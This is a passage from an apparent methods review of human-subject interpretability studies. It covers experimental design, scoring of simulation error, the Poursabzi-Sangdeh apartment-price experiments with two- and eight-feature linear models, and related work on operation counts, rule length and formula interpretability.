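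The result also depends on how the researcher presents each model. Slack and colleagues showed decision trees as flow charts, and logistic regressions and neural networks as worksheets of multiplications and additions with blanks to fill in. They suspected that people simulated the latter two about equally well because their worksheets were similar.

A researcher can also test the same people before and after they see an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows this two-phase design for forward simulation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation, both for language models. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but their participants were also seeing the same examples and answering the same questions for the second time. A control group that completed both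 rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

### Training examples and test inputs

People can learn about a model from its outputs alone, so every group needs the same training examples. Nofshin and colleagues used ten examples and asked participants to write down a strategy before the test began.

Typical test inputs show how people would do in ordinary use, but participants can often guess the outputs from general knowledge, such as that larger apartments cost more. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that guessing the truth did not help. A study of price predictions could similarly include apartments that the model prices well above or below what they sold for.

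Lage et al. and Nofshin et al. instead made up tasks about aliens, so that participants could have no relevant knowledge. This isolates the effect of the explanation, but real readers know things about apartments, and that knowledge may help or mislead them.

Unusual inputs, such as a studio apartment with four bathrooms, test whether people can predict the model's output even when it is absurd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the unusual apartments last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

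Inputs outside the training range test whether people know how the model extrapolates. Suppose the largest apartment in the data has 120 square metres. For a 200-square-metre apartment, the linear formula still adds $4,000 per square metre, while a tree predicts the same price as for an otherwise identical apartment of 120 square metres. The researcher should report results for typical, unusual and out-of-range inputs separately, because an overall average depends on how many of each the study includes.

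Nofshin and colleagues chose many of their 30 test inputs using simulated participants. They favoured inputs where the simulated participant succeeded with the explanation the researchers expected to work best and failed with the others. This makes a difference between explanations easier to detect in a small study, but the difference will probably be larger than on ordinary inputs.

### Visibility, calculators and time

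Keeping the formula on the screen lets the study test whether people can use it without also testing their memory. Hase and Bansal hid the training examples during the prediction rounds, and some participants said they found it hard to retain what they had learned.

Slack and colleagues let people type calculations into a search engine. With that help, working through a long formula tests patience and careful copying more than mental arithmetic. The researcher should allow the tools that the model's intended readers will have, and list them in the report.

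Response time is worth recording even when a study sets no time limit. Some participants in Slack and colleagues' study spent more than 30 minutes simulating a neural network, which few people would do outside a paid study. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. More complicated rules led to slower answers but had no significant effect on accuracy, so a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the difference.

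Nofshin and colleagues added time pressure to one version of their forward test, with a countdown for the whole test and a recommended time per question. They expected shorter explanations to help most under pressure. Across all participants, they found no significant difference between types of explanation. Among the better-scoring half of each group, people given short explanations did better than those given the most faithful explanations. This evidence is weak because each half contained only about five people, and selecting people by score makes the groups look more consistent than they are.

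### Screening and expertise

Online studies lose very different shares of their participants to screening.

| Study | Recruited | Kept | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | 900 | 367 | Answer all three questions in a practice set correctly, with two attempts |
| Nofshin and colleagues | 287 | 156 | Pass comprehension checks |
| Slack and colleagues | 1,000 | 930 | Do a simple addition and report having tried |

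Lage and colleagues wanted to exclude people who were rushing to get paid, but acknowledged that their exclusion rule may have raised the accuracy rates. Their results describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

Screening causes a more serious problem when it removes more people from one group than from another. Suppose 10% of participants fail a check on a two-feature formula and 40% fail the same check on an eight-feature formula. The people left in the eight-feature group will tend to be better at arithmetic, so their formula will look easier than it is. The researcher can avoid this by screening people on general ability before assigning them to groups, and can also report the results with everyone included.

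Participants' expertise limits who the results apply to. Hase and Bansal recruited undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations used ideas such as conditional probability. Slack and colleagues required only a high-school education. We can't tell from either sample how well a property valuer would predict a model's output.

### Scoring the guesses

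Suppose a participant guesses the prices, in millions of dollars, that a model predicts for four apartments. The last column shows the error from guessing 1.1, the model's average prediction, for every apartment.

| Apartment | Model's output | Guess | Simulation error | Error of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
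| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.175 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Her mean simulation error is 0.125, or $125,000. The constant guess has an error of 0.2, so her improvement over it is

1 − 0.125 ÷ 0.2 = 37.5%

Suppose a second model's outputs are 0.95, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.05, which have the same average as the first model's outputs but half the spread. Guessing the average of 1.1 every time gives errors of 0.15, 0, 0.2 and 0.05, for a mean error of 0.1. Halving every output's distance from the average always halves this constant-guess error. Someone who knew only the second model's average output would have a lower simulation error than the participant who studied the first model. A model that gave almost every apartment the same price would seem very easy to simulate, so researchers should report the constant-guess error next to the simulation error.

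In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, the model's rounded price predictions for the ten ordinary test apartments ranged from $600,000 to $2 million. A participant who always guessed the average of these predictions would have been off by about $390,000.

A single average can hide the pattern of the mistakes. Apartment 3 accounts for 60% of the participant's total error. Her guesses are also too high by $75,000 on average, which may mean that she has misremembered the intercept or a coefficient. Reporting the error for each input and the average signed error would show both patterns.

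For questions about changes, the researcher should score the change the participant predicts. Suppose the model's predicted price falls from $310,000 to $290,000, and a participant guesses $320,000 and then $300,000. Both guesses are $10,000 too high, but she has predicted the change exactly.

Asking people how well they understand the model can't replace scoring their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly. For the film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

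### People who never see the model

A participant who beats a constant guess knows something about how the outputs vary, but she may have known it before the study. A second group should see the same inputs and training examples without the formula, to measure how much the formula helps. If this group's mean error is 0.16 and the formula group's is 0.125, the formula reduces the error by 22%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar comparison for classifiers, subtracting accuracy without explanations from accuracy with them, but automated agents make the predictions instead of people.

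The baseline group must guess the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a group with no model, but those participants estimated apartment sale prices, so their answers can't serve as a baseline for simulation error. The groups that saw the model's predictions but not its coefficients are a better comparison.

A placebo explanation is another useful control. It looks like a real one but contains random numbers, so it measures how well people predict the model's output when they have to rely on other clues on the screen.

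### Repeated answers from the same people

A study with 100 people and ten questions each has 1,000 answers, but they are not independent. Someone who guesses high on one apartment will probably guess high on the next. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 answers are worth only about 270 independent ones for estimating a group's average error:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 270

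A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each participant her own adjustment:

simulation error = effect of the display + adjustment for the person + adjustment for the input + noise

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model of this kind to control for differences between participants. The adjustment for the input matters when a researcher wants to generalize beyond the apartments she tested. If everyone sees the same ten apartments, recruiting more people makes the results for those ten more precise but provides little information about others. To account for this, Hase and Bansal repeatedly resampled both participants and questions from their data, recalculated the effect each time, and used the variation to compute margins of error.

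### Item-response models and the ridge result

Item-response models come from psychological and educational testing, where people differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, applied one to explanations of regression models:

probability of a correct answer = logit⁻¹(person's ability + question's easiness + effects of the conditions)

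The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 73%.

In each of ten trials, the 796 participants saw two models' predictions for an Airbnb listing, the models' errors, and bar charts of the most important features. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings, but did not predict either model's output themselves. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the correct answer because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

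Each participant saw one type of chart: ridge coefficients, lasso coefficients, SHAP values for a black-box model, or random numbers as a placebo. The "dense" data had 19 numeric features, and the "sparse" data had eight more, most of them categorical.

| Chart | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
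| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group chose correctly 60.2% of the time, which suggests that something other than the charts helped people choose. Dinu and colleagues think participants may have picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing shown. That would give the correct answer in six of the ten sparse trials and five of the ten dense ones. Compared with the placebo group, the SHAP group did about 9 points better, at 69.5%, and the ridge group about 13 points worse, at 46.7%.

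Dinu and colleagues report that ridge regression did best with everything else equal, but worst on the sparse data. Its raw lead over the lasso on the dense data is only one percentage point, so this is weak evidence that people understand ridge regression better.

The groups also saw different pairs of models. On the sparse data, the two models in the SHAP condition had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. On the dense data, the two ridge models were almost tied, at 0.448 and 0.440. People may have done well with SHAP partly because the test scores of its two models were so far apart.

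Questions differed in difficulty more than people differed in ability. Even by a cautious estimate, the standard deviation of question easiness was 0.59 in log-odds, so a question one standard deviation easier would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 64%. That difference was larger than nearly all the estimated effects of the conditions. In a study with only a few test inputs, the choice of inputs could easily matter more than the choice of model.

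The number of features in the chart had no clear effect. Dinu and colleagues contrast this with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people are better at simulating a two-feature formula. Both results can be true, because working out a model's output and judging its accuracy are different tasks.

### Sample size and preregistration

The researcher should decide what difference would matter and recruit enough people to detect it. For two groups, a common rule of thumb is

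people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

where the standard deviation is that of the participants' average errors. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is $100,000, detecting a difference of $50,000 takes 64 people per group, and $25,000 takes 256.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to choose their first sample of about 250 people per group. They aimed to detect a $50,000 difference in how much people's own price estimates differed from the model's, which is a separate outcome from simulation error. Nofshin and colleagues had a median of ten people per condition. By the rule of thumb, that is enough to detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so their null results are weak evidence against moderate effects.

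Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting data. The plan should fix the main outcome, test inputs, exclusion rule and baseline, since a researcher who chooses these afterwards can often find a version that favours her model. Slack and colleagues preregistered their predictions that more operations would mean longer times and lower accuracy, and listed further questions as exploratory. They also corrected for all 28 tests they considered, although they reported only 15, so a result needed an uncorrected p-value below about 0.0018 to count as significant at the 5% level.

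### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The explanation contains the answer | People with the explanation are nearly perfect and answer within seconds |
| The model's outputs barely vary | A constant guess does as well as the participants |
| People guess the real outcome instead of the model's output | Guesses are closer to actual prices than to the model's prices where the two differ |
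| Something else on the screen gives a clue | The placebo group does better than chance |
| Some people never understood the task | Scores form two clusters, one of them at the level of guessing |
| Arithmetic is the obstacle | Errors shrink sharply when people have a calculator |
| One test input drives the result | The difference between groups disappears without that input |
| Screening has changed the groups | Pass rates differ between conditions |

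A pilot can catch some of these problems early. Slack and colleagues watched a student work through the tasks and then ran two trials with about 40 people. The researchers dropped their ten-feature dataset because the trials took so long. The pilots did not reveal a software error that ended the main survey early for people who received either of two of the eight inputs for one tree, so the final data contain no answers for those two inputs.

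## Experiments with two-feature and eight-feature linear models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a model is easier to understand with two features than with eight, and with a visible formula than with a hidden one. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Participants were best at predicting the model's output when it had two features and a visible formula. But they made no better use of that model's predictions, and in three of the four experiments, seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model's large mistake.

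### Two formulas with the same displayed predictions

The team took apartments sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015, fitted a linear model to the two most predictive features, and rounded the coefficients:

price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The eight-feature model keeps these three numbers, with coefficients fitted only for the other six features. It also adds $90,000 per bedroom and $100,000 for each mile to the subway and each mile to a school. It subtracts $25,000 per room, $200 per day on the market and $110 per dollar of maintenance fee.

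One of the test apartments had two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,080 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,170,000 for it. The six extra terms in the eight-feature model add up to −$3,960, so that model predicts $1,166,040. Participants saw $1.2 million with either model, because the team rounded every displayed prediction to the nearest $100,000. The team used only ordinary test apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices, so the groups differed only in how the screen presented the model.

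Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, divided into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden coefficients, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, even when the model used only two.

Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, the four groups with a model then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the sale price themselves. The first three columns of results below are averages over the ten ordinary apartments among those twelve.

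| Model shown | Simulation error | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error against the actual price | Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
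| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

### Guessing what the model would predict

As the team had predicted, people who saw the two-feature formula had a lower simulation error than the other three groups combined (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001).

People who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients had the highest simulation error of any group. Showing the coefficients reduced the error by $74,000 for the two-feature model but increased it by $22,000 for the eight-feature model.

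The eight-feature model's outputs were no harder to guess than the two-feature model's. Someone who ignored six of its terms and rounded the result to the nearest $100,000 would have matched its displayed price on all ten ordinary apartments. People who couldn't see the coefficients had to rely on the practice apartments and their own sense of prices, yet they guessed better than people who could see all nine numbers.

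The team noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. They tested it by comparing the visible eight-feature group with the other three combined (t(994) = 7.96), but much of that difference comes from the visible two-feature group's very low error. The visible and hidden eight-feature groups differed by $22,000. The published averages and test statistics imply a standard error of about $10,000 for that gap, so it is only modest evidence. In Experiment 2 the same gap was about three standard errors, so the effect is probably real. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have released their data and code, so anyone can run the comparison exactly.

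All four groups had learned something about the model. Compared with the $390,000 error of a constant guess, the visible two-feature group's error was 66% lower and the visible eight-feature group's was 33% lower. But even the best group can't have been doing the arithmetic consistently, because someone who worked out the two-feature formula exactly, without rounding, would have been off by only about $27,000 on average.

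A coefficient count ranks the two visible formulas correctly, but it gives no hint that people would do better with the longer one hidden.

### Following the model on ordinary apartments

Participants would have predicted prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. Copying its predictions would have given an average error of about $165,000 against the actual prices. People with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000, which was still much better than people without one, who were off by $331,000.

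The team expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but detected no difference (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). These figures imply a standard error of about $7,000, so the visible two-feature model is unlikely to have brought people's estimates closer to its predictions by much more than $10,000.

People said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates did not reflect this added confidence, and the difference in confidence was not significant in Experiment 2.

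Two later forecasting studies also give little reason to expect large benefits from showing people how a model works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who were shown how the model worked made somewhat smaller errors when predicting demand for bikes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.090). *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found that transparency made people adjust a model's forecasts less, but participants who received no explanation of the model reported the best understanding.

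*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) found that participants outperformed a deliberately weakened model. Their average error was 99.3, compared with 120.6 for the model. All participants received some form of explanation of the model, so the result does not show how much the explanations contributed.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Both New York models add $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. To exploit this, the team invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives

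3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

and the eight-feature model gives $1,475,960, so both displayed $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the two-feature prediction would be $816,000.

The invented apartment has no true price, but similar ones in the team's data sold for much less than $1.5 million. A one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 750 square feet sold for $649,000, and one with a single bathroom and 788 square feet sold for $1.17 million.

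People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its price than people who could not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The team had expected visible coefficients to help people catch the mistake, since the $350,000 was on the screen.

Participants also priced the $649,000 apartment, for which the models predicted $1.2 million and $1.1 million. The distance between people's estimates and the model's did not differ significantly among the four groups. But that measure is an absolute distance, so it does not distinguish a downward correction from an estimate above the model's price. People with visible coefficients made larger errors relative to the actual sale price than people with hidden ones, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

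Experiment 2 repeated the study with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The main results held:

- Simulation error was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and $26,000 for the visible eight-feature model. For the hidden models it was $20,000 with two features and $22,000 with eight.
- People again followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.626).
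- On the three-bathroom apartment, people with visible coefficients again corrected the model less (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). This time the team had registered the direction of the effect in advance.

### Estimating the price before seeing the model

An estimate close to the model's can mean that someone took its advice, or that she already agreed with it. Experiment 3 separated these by asking 1,000 new participants for a price before and after they saw the model. The team then calculated the weight of advice:

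weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose someone first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million, and settles on $1.1 million. She has moved halfway to the prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected two price estimates for each apartment, one before and one after showing the model's prediction, then moved on to the next apartment. People with the visible two-feature model began giving first estimates close to the model's prediction, apparently because they had learned the values for bathrooms and floor area from earlier apartments. This would have distorted the measure, so in the main experiment people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there was a model.

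The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The registered comparison, between the visible two-feature and hidden eight-feature models, again showed no significant difference (p = 0.205). A fifth group saw the hidden model's predictions labelled as coming from a "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely.

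The paper's appendix complicates this null result. Taken together, people in the two visible groups gave more weight to the model's advice than people in the two hidden groups (p = 0.001). In Experiment 1, the same pooled comparison went the other way, with people who saw visible models staying slightly further from the models' predictions on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). The team had not registered either comparison as a hypothesis. Because the two results point in opposite directions, they are weak evidence that visible coefficients generally make people follow a model more or less.

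On the three-bathroom apartment, visibility no longer made any detectable difference (p = 0.847).

### Pointing out the unusual apartments

The team proposed two reasons why the difference had disappeared. The first is information overload. People looking at a formula may not notice that an apartment is odd, and estimating its price before seeing any formula makes them examine it carefully. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's output while they gave their own estimate. Those who simulated the model well therefore had a high anchor. Those who couldn't see the coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor.

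If so, simulating the model well could have made people worse at correcting it. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the two estimates separately. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a house-price study with 236 participants, asked only for the true price in the first block of trials and added the question about the AI's prediction in the second.

Experiment 4 dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's output. Its 800 new participants all used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. For the unusual apartments, half of them saw a red message that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The team also added an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million.

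| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with visible coefficients gave estimates about $110,000 higher on both apartments than people with hidden coefficients. No simulated price was on the screen, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the difference. The message lowered estimates in both groups, and the remaining differences between them were not significant.

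The gap disappeared for the larger apartment but was still about $50,000 for the smaller one (p = 0.101). The reported figures are too imprecise to show that the message reduced the gap for the smaller apartment.

These results are consistent with information overload but do not establish it, because the experiments did not record where people looked or how they reasoned. If overload were the cause, eight visible coefficients should also distract people more than two, yet in Experiment 1 the eight-feature group gave the lower average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment ($1.38 million against $1.48 million). A formula may instead make a high price look justified by showing where every dollar comes from. The message would help in that case too, because it tells people that something is wrong with the apartment.

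The team suggests warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until users ask for them. The fourth experiment supports the warning. The third experiment is only indirect evidence for asking users first, because it also changed other parts of the procedure. The team did not test hiding the coefficients.

### Registered hypotheses and post-hoc findings

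Registration covered some of these findings and not others.

| Question | Registered in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visible two-feature model easiest to simulate? | Yes, Experiments 1 and 2 | Yes in both |
| Do people follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature model? | Yes, Experiments 1 to 3 | No detectable difference |
| Does visibility affect correction of the three-bathroom price? | Yes, but with a direction only in Experiment 2 | Less correction in Experiments 1 and 2, and in 4 without the message; no difference in 3 |
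| Does a message about unusual apartments change correction? | Yes, without a direction | More correction |
| Is the visible eight-feature model hardest to simulate? | No | Yes in Experiments 1 and 2 |
| Do people with that model follow it least and estimate prices least accurately? | No | Yes in Experiments 1 and 2, by small amounts |

The differences in the last row have little practical importance. In Experiment 1, the largest difference in price error between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price. The largest difference in simulation error was $129,000. Some groups therefore predicted the model's output much better than others, but their own price estimates were hardly more accurate.

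### Lay participants, one market and linear formulas

The participants were members of the public who took part in one short session. A property valuer might notice a third bathroom immediately, and someone who used the same eight-feature formula every day might learn which terms to ignore.

The particular features may also have affected the results. The eight-feature formula subtracts money for each additional room because the room count overlaps with the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the team acknowledges that this could have looked like a mistake. Adding $100,000 for each mile from the subway could have looked just as odd.

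People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it didn't use, and may have thought it was missing something. Nobody told them that those facts would have added almost nothing to its accuracy. In other settings, the information a model leaves out is valuable. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) gave people a linear model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, and showed them three features that the model lacked. The researchers had picked those three because they were the most predictive of price, so participants had good reason to depart from the model's predictions.

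All the models in the New York experiments were linear, including the hidden ones. Participants could not know this, and the team meant the hidden condition to represent a model of any complexity. But when a hidden model's predictions depend mostly on floor area and the number of bathrooms, they are fairly easy to guess from examples. The predictions of a neural network with strong interactions might be much harder to guess, and even a long visible formula could be easier to predict by comparison.

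Visible coefficients are also easier to use in a linear model than in a logistic model, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), people were shown the coefficients of logistic models and of linearized versions of those models. People were only slightly better with the linearized models at saying which way the output would move, but far better at saying by how much.

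## Tests of operation counts, rule length and formula size

The New York experiments compared formulas of only two lengths, so they can't show how difficulty grows with length. Three groups of researchers tested a wider range. One had people run classifiers by hand and counted the operations, another timed people as they read sets of rules, and a third surveyed people about mathematical formulas and fitted an equation to their answers. More complexity generally made people slower, but its effect on errors was much less consistent.

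### Running classifiers by hand

Slack and colleagues gave each participant a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. Every model gave a yes-or-no answer based on two, three or five numbers. The participant worked out the model's answer for one set of inputs, then worked it out again with one number changed, which the researchers call a "what if" question.

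The researchers rewrote each model's prediction code in plain Python and counted every arithmetic and yes-or-no operation as it ran. At each question in a tree, the program performs three operations. It looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. It performs two more at the leaf, so a path with five questions takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. Someone following the flow chart makes only the five or ten comparisons. For trees, the operation count therefore depends only on the length of the path.

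For logistic regressions and neural networks, the count is the same for every input and varies only between datasets. With four datasets, each of these model types had at most four different counts.

The table shows the share of the 930 participants who answered correctly.

| Model | Original input | "What if" question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
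| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If everyone who couldn't work out the original answer guessed at random, only about 54% of people worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. On the "what if" question, people did not do significantly better than guessing for neural networks after correction for multiple tests.

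People took longer as the number of operations rose, as the researchers had predicted. Accuracy showed a clear decline only for trees, and the researchers plot this trend without estimating how much accuracy fell with each added operation. They found no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks, so only one model type supports their general conclusion that accuracy falls as operations increase.

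The differences between model types are hard to attribute to operation count. The neural networks' counts did not overlap with the logistic regressions', so the two cannot be compared at the same count. Trees required a different kind of operation from both, and comparing −80 with a cut-off is easier than multiplying −218 by 0.2. Trees were also presented as flow charts, while the other two were presented as worksheets.

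The worksheets probably made the arithmetic models look easier than they are, because participants did not have to plan the calculation. For the "what if" question, participants could see their earlier working but had no blanks to fill in, and the neural network did worst on it. A fairer test of operation counts would use the same kind of worksheet for a long logistic regression and a neural network with the same number of operations.

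A yes-or-no answer can also be right despite an arithmetic mistake. The logistic worksheet ends by converting a total into a probability, and the answer is "yes" if the probability is at least 0.5, which means a total of zero or more. Someone who calculated a total of 12 instead of 40 would still answer correctly. In a regression model the total is the prediction, so the same mistake would produce a large error.

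### Reading longer rule sets

A team from Harvard and Google studied sets of if-then rules about what aliens eat or which medicines they need. One rule, for example, recommends dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. The team varied the number of rules (lines), the number of terms in each rule's output, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred. A new concept might be "windy", defined as "checking the news or coughing". They either defined it on its own line or wrote out the phrase wherever it applied.

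Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* and analysed data from 452 of them. Participants only had to check whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. The follow-up, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), recruited 900 people and also asked them to predict recommendations and to say whether changing a condition would matter. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

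| Change to the rules | Narayanan, recipes | Narayanan, medicines | Lage, recipes | Lage, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of defined separately | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

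A new concept increased time more than any other single addition. Repetition added little time, and its effect was significant only in Narayanan and colleagues' recipe experiment. According to the follow-up's text, lines and output terms had significant effects on time only for recipes, but the p-values in its results table indicate that the effects were significant for medicines instead.

Whether extra lines or new concepts slow readers more depends on how many of each the researchers added. In the earlier study, going from two lines to ten added about 26 to 30 seconds, similar to the 18 to 34 seconds added by going from one new concept to five. In the follow-up, the eight extra lines added only 8 or 9 seconds, possibly because Lage and colleagues had each condition appear three times regardless of the rule set's length, so readers could skip most of the additional lines.

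Narayanan and colleagues expected separate definitions to help, but people were faster when the whole phrase appeared in the rule. A separate definition gives the reader another line to find, although the researchers thought the effect was too large for that to explain all of it.

Accuracy was less sensitive to complexity, and the follow-up found no significant effects on it. In the earlier study, the only two effects on accuracy that remained significant after correction were for medicines, where accuracy fell with each extra line and rose with each new concept. The paper describes the estimates as logistic regression weights, but their implied standard errors are far too small for that with 73 people answering 12 questions each. If the estimates are instead changes in the proportion correct, each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or about 14 points for eight lines, and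 each new concept raised it by 4.3 points.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder task may sometimes make people slow down and concentrate, which could explain why concepts helped. The follow-up did not reproduce either effect, so both effects are tentative. The instructions and screening in both studies also favoured accuracy, which would make complexity affect response times more than accuracy.

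All the outputs were categories, such as vegetables or antibiotics, and readers could ignore any rule whose conditions did not apply. Someone using a linear formula has to use every term, so the seconds per line are a poor guide to the seconds per coefficient. They are more relevant to regression trees and rule-based regression, where the reader also looks for the rule that applies and then reads off a number.

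The finding about definitions might matter for formulas that use intermediate quantities. Suppose a formula for apartment prices first defines "usable area" as floor area minus 8 square metres per bathroom. Readers might be quicker if the subtraction appeared directly in the price formula. But if usable area appeared three times, a separate definition would let them calculate it once instead of three times, and rule sets offer no comparable saving. Narayanan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to regression.

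### An equation for the interpretability of a formula

The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* used numerical outputs. The team generated 1,000 random formulas built from up to four variables, along with constants, arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They recruited 334 people through universities, Reddit and Twitter, and each answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options.

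In one question, people had to approximate the value of (5x₁ + 1) ÷ cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. In other questions, people had to match a formula to its graph, or say whether the formula stayed bounded and defined while one variable moved through an interval.

Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer. The team rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and scored each type of formula by multiplying the average confidence by the share of correct answers. If 80% of answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.6, the score would be 48%. The team pooled the questions on simulatability and decomposability, so the score can't show whether a feature of the formula affects one more than the other.

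The researchers then grouped answers about formulas with the same four counts, dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, and fitted a linear equation to the remaining 73 groups:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4a − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the formula's size in unweighted tokens, o is the number of operations, a is the number of operations that are not basic arithmetic, such as sines, and c is how deeply these non-arithmetic operations are nested. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, describe c as the maximum length of consecutive compositions, so the sine of a square root has a c of 2.

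| Formula | ℓ | o | a | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| sin(√(3x₁ + x₂)) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 59.9 |

The two formulas are the same size, but their scores differ by 16 points. (If one function inside another counted as a single composition, c would be 1 and the lower score would be 64.4.) Adding another coefficient and feature to a linear formula lowers its score by only 1.8 points, because it adds four tokens and two operations. By this equation, the sine and square root lower the score nearly as much as nine additional linear terms would.

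The equation gives the two-feature New York price formula a score of 75.3 and the eight-feature one a score of 64.5. This agrees with the finding that people were better at simulating the shorter formula. But the longer formula has twice as many variables as any in the survey, so its score is an extrapolation.

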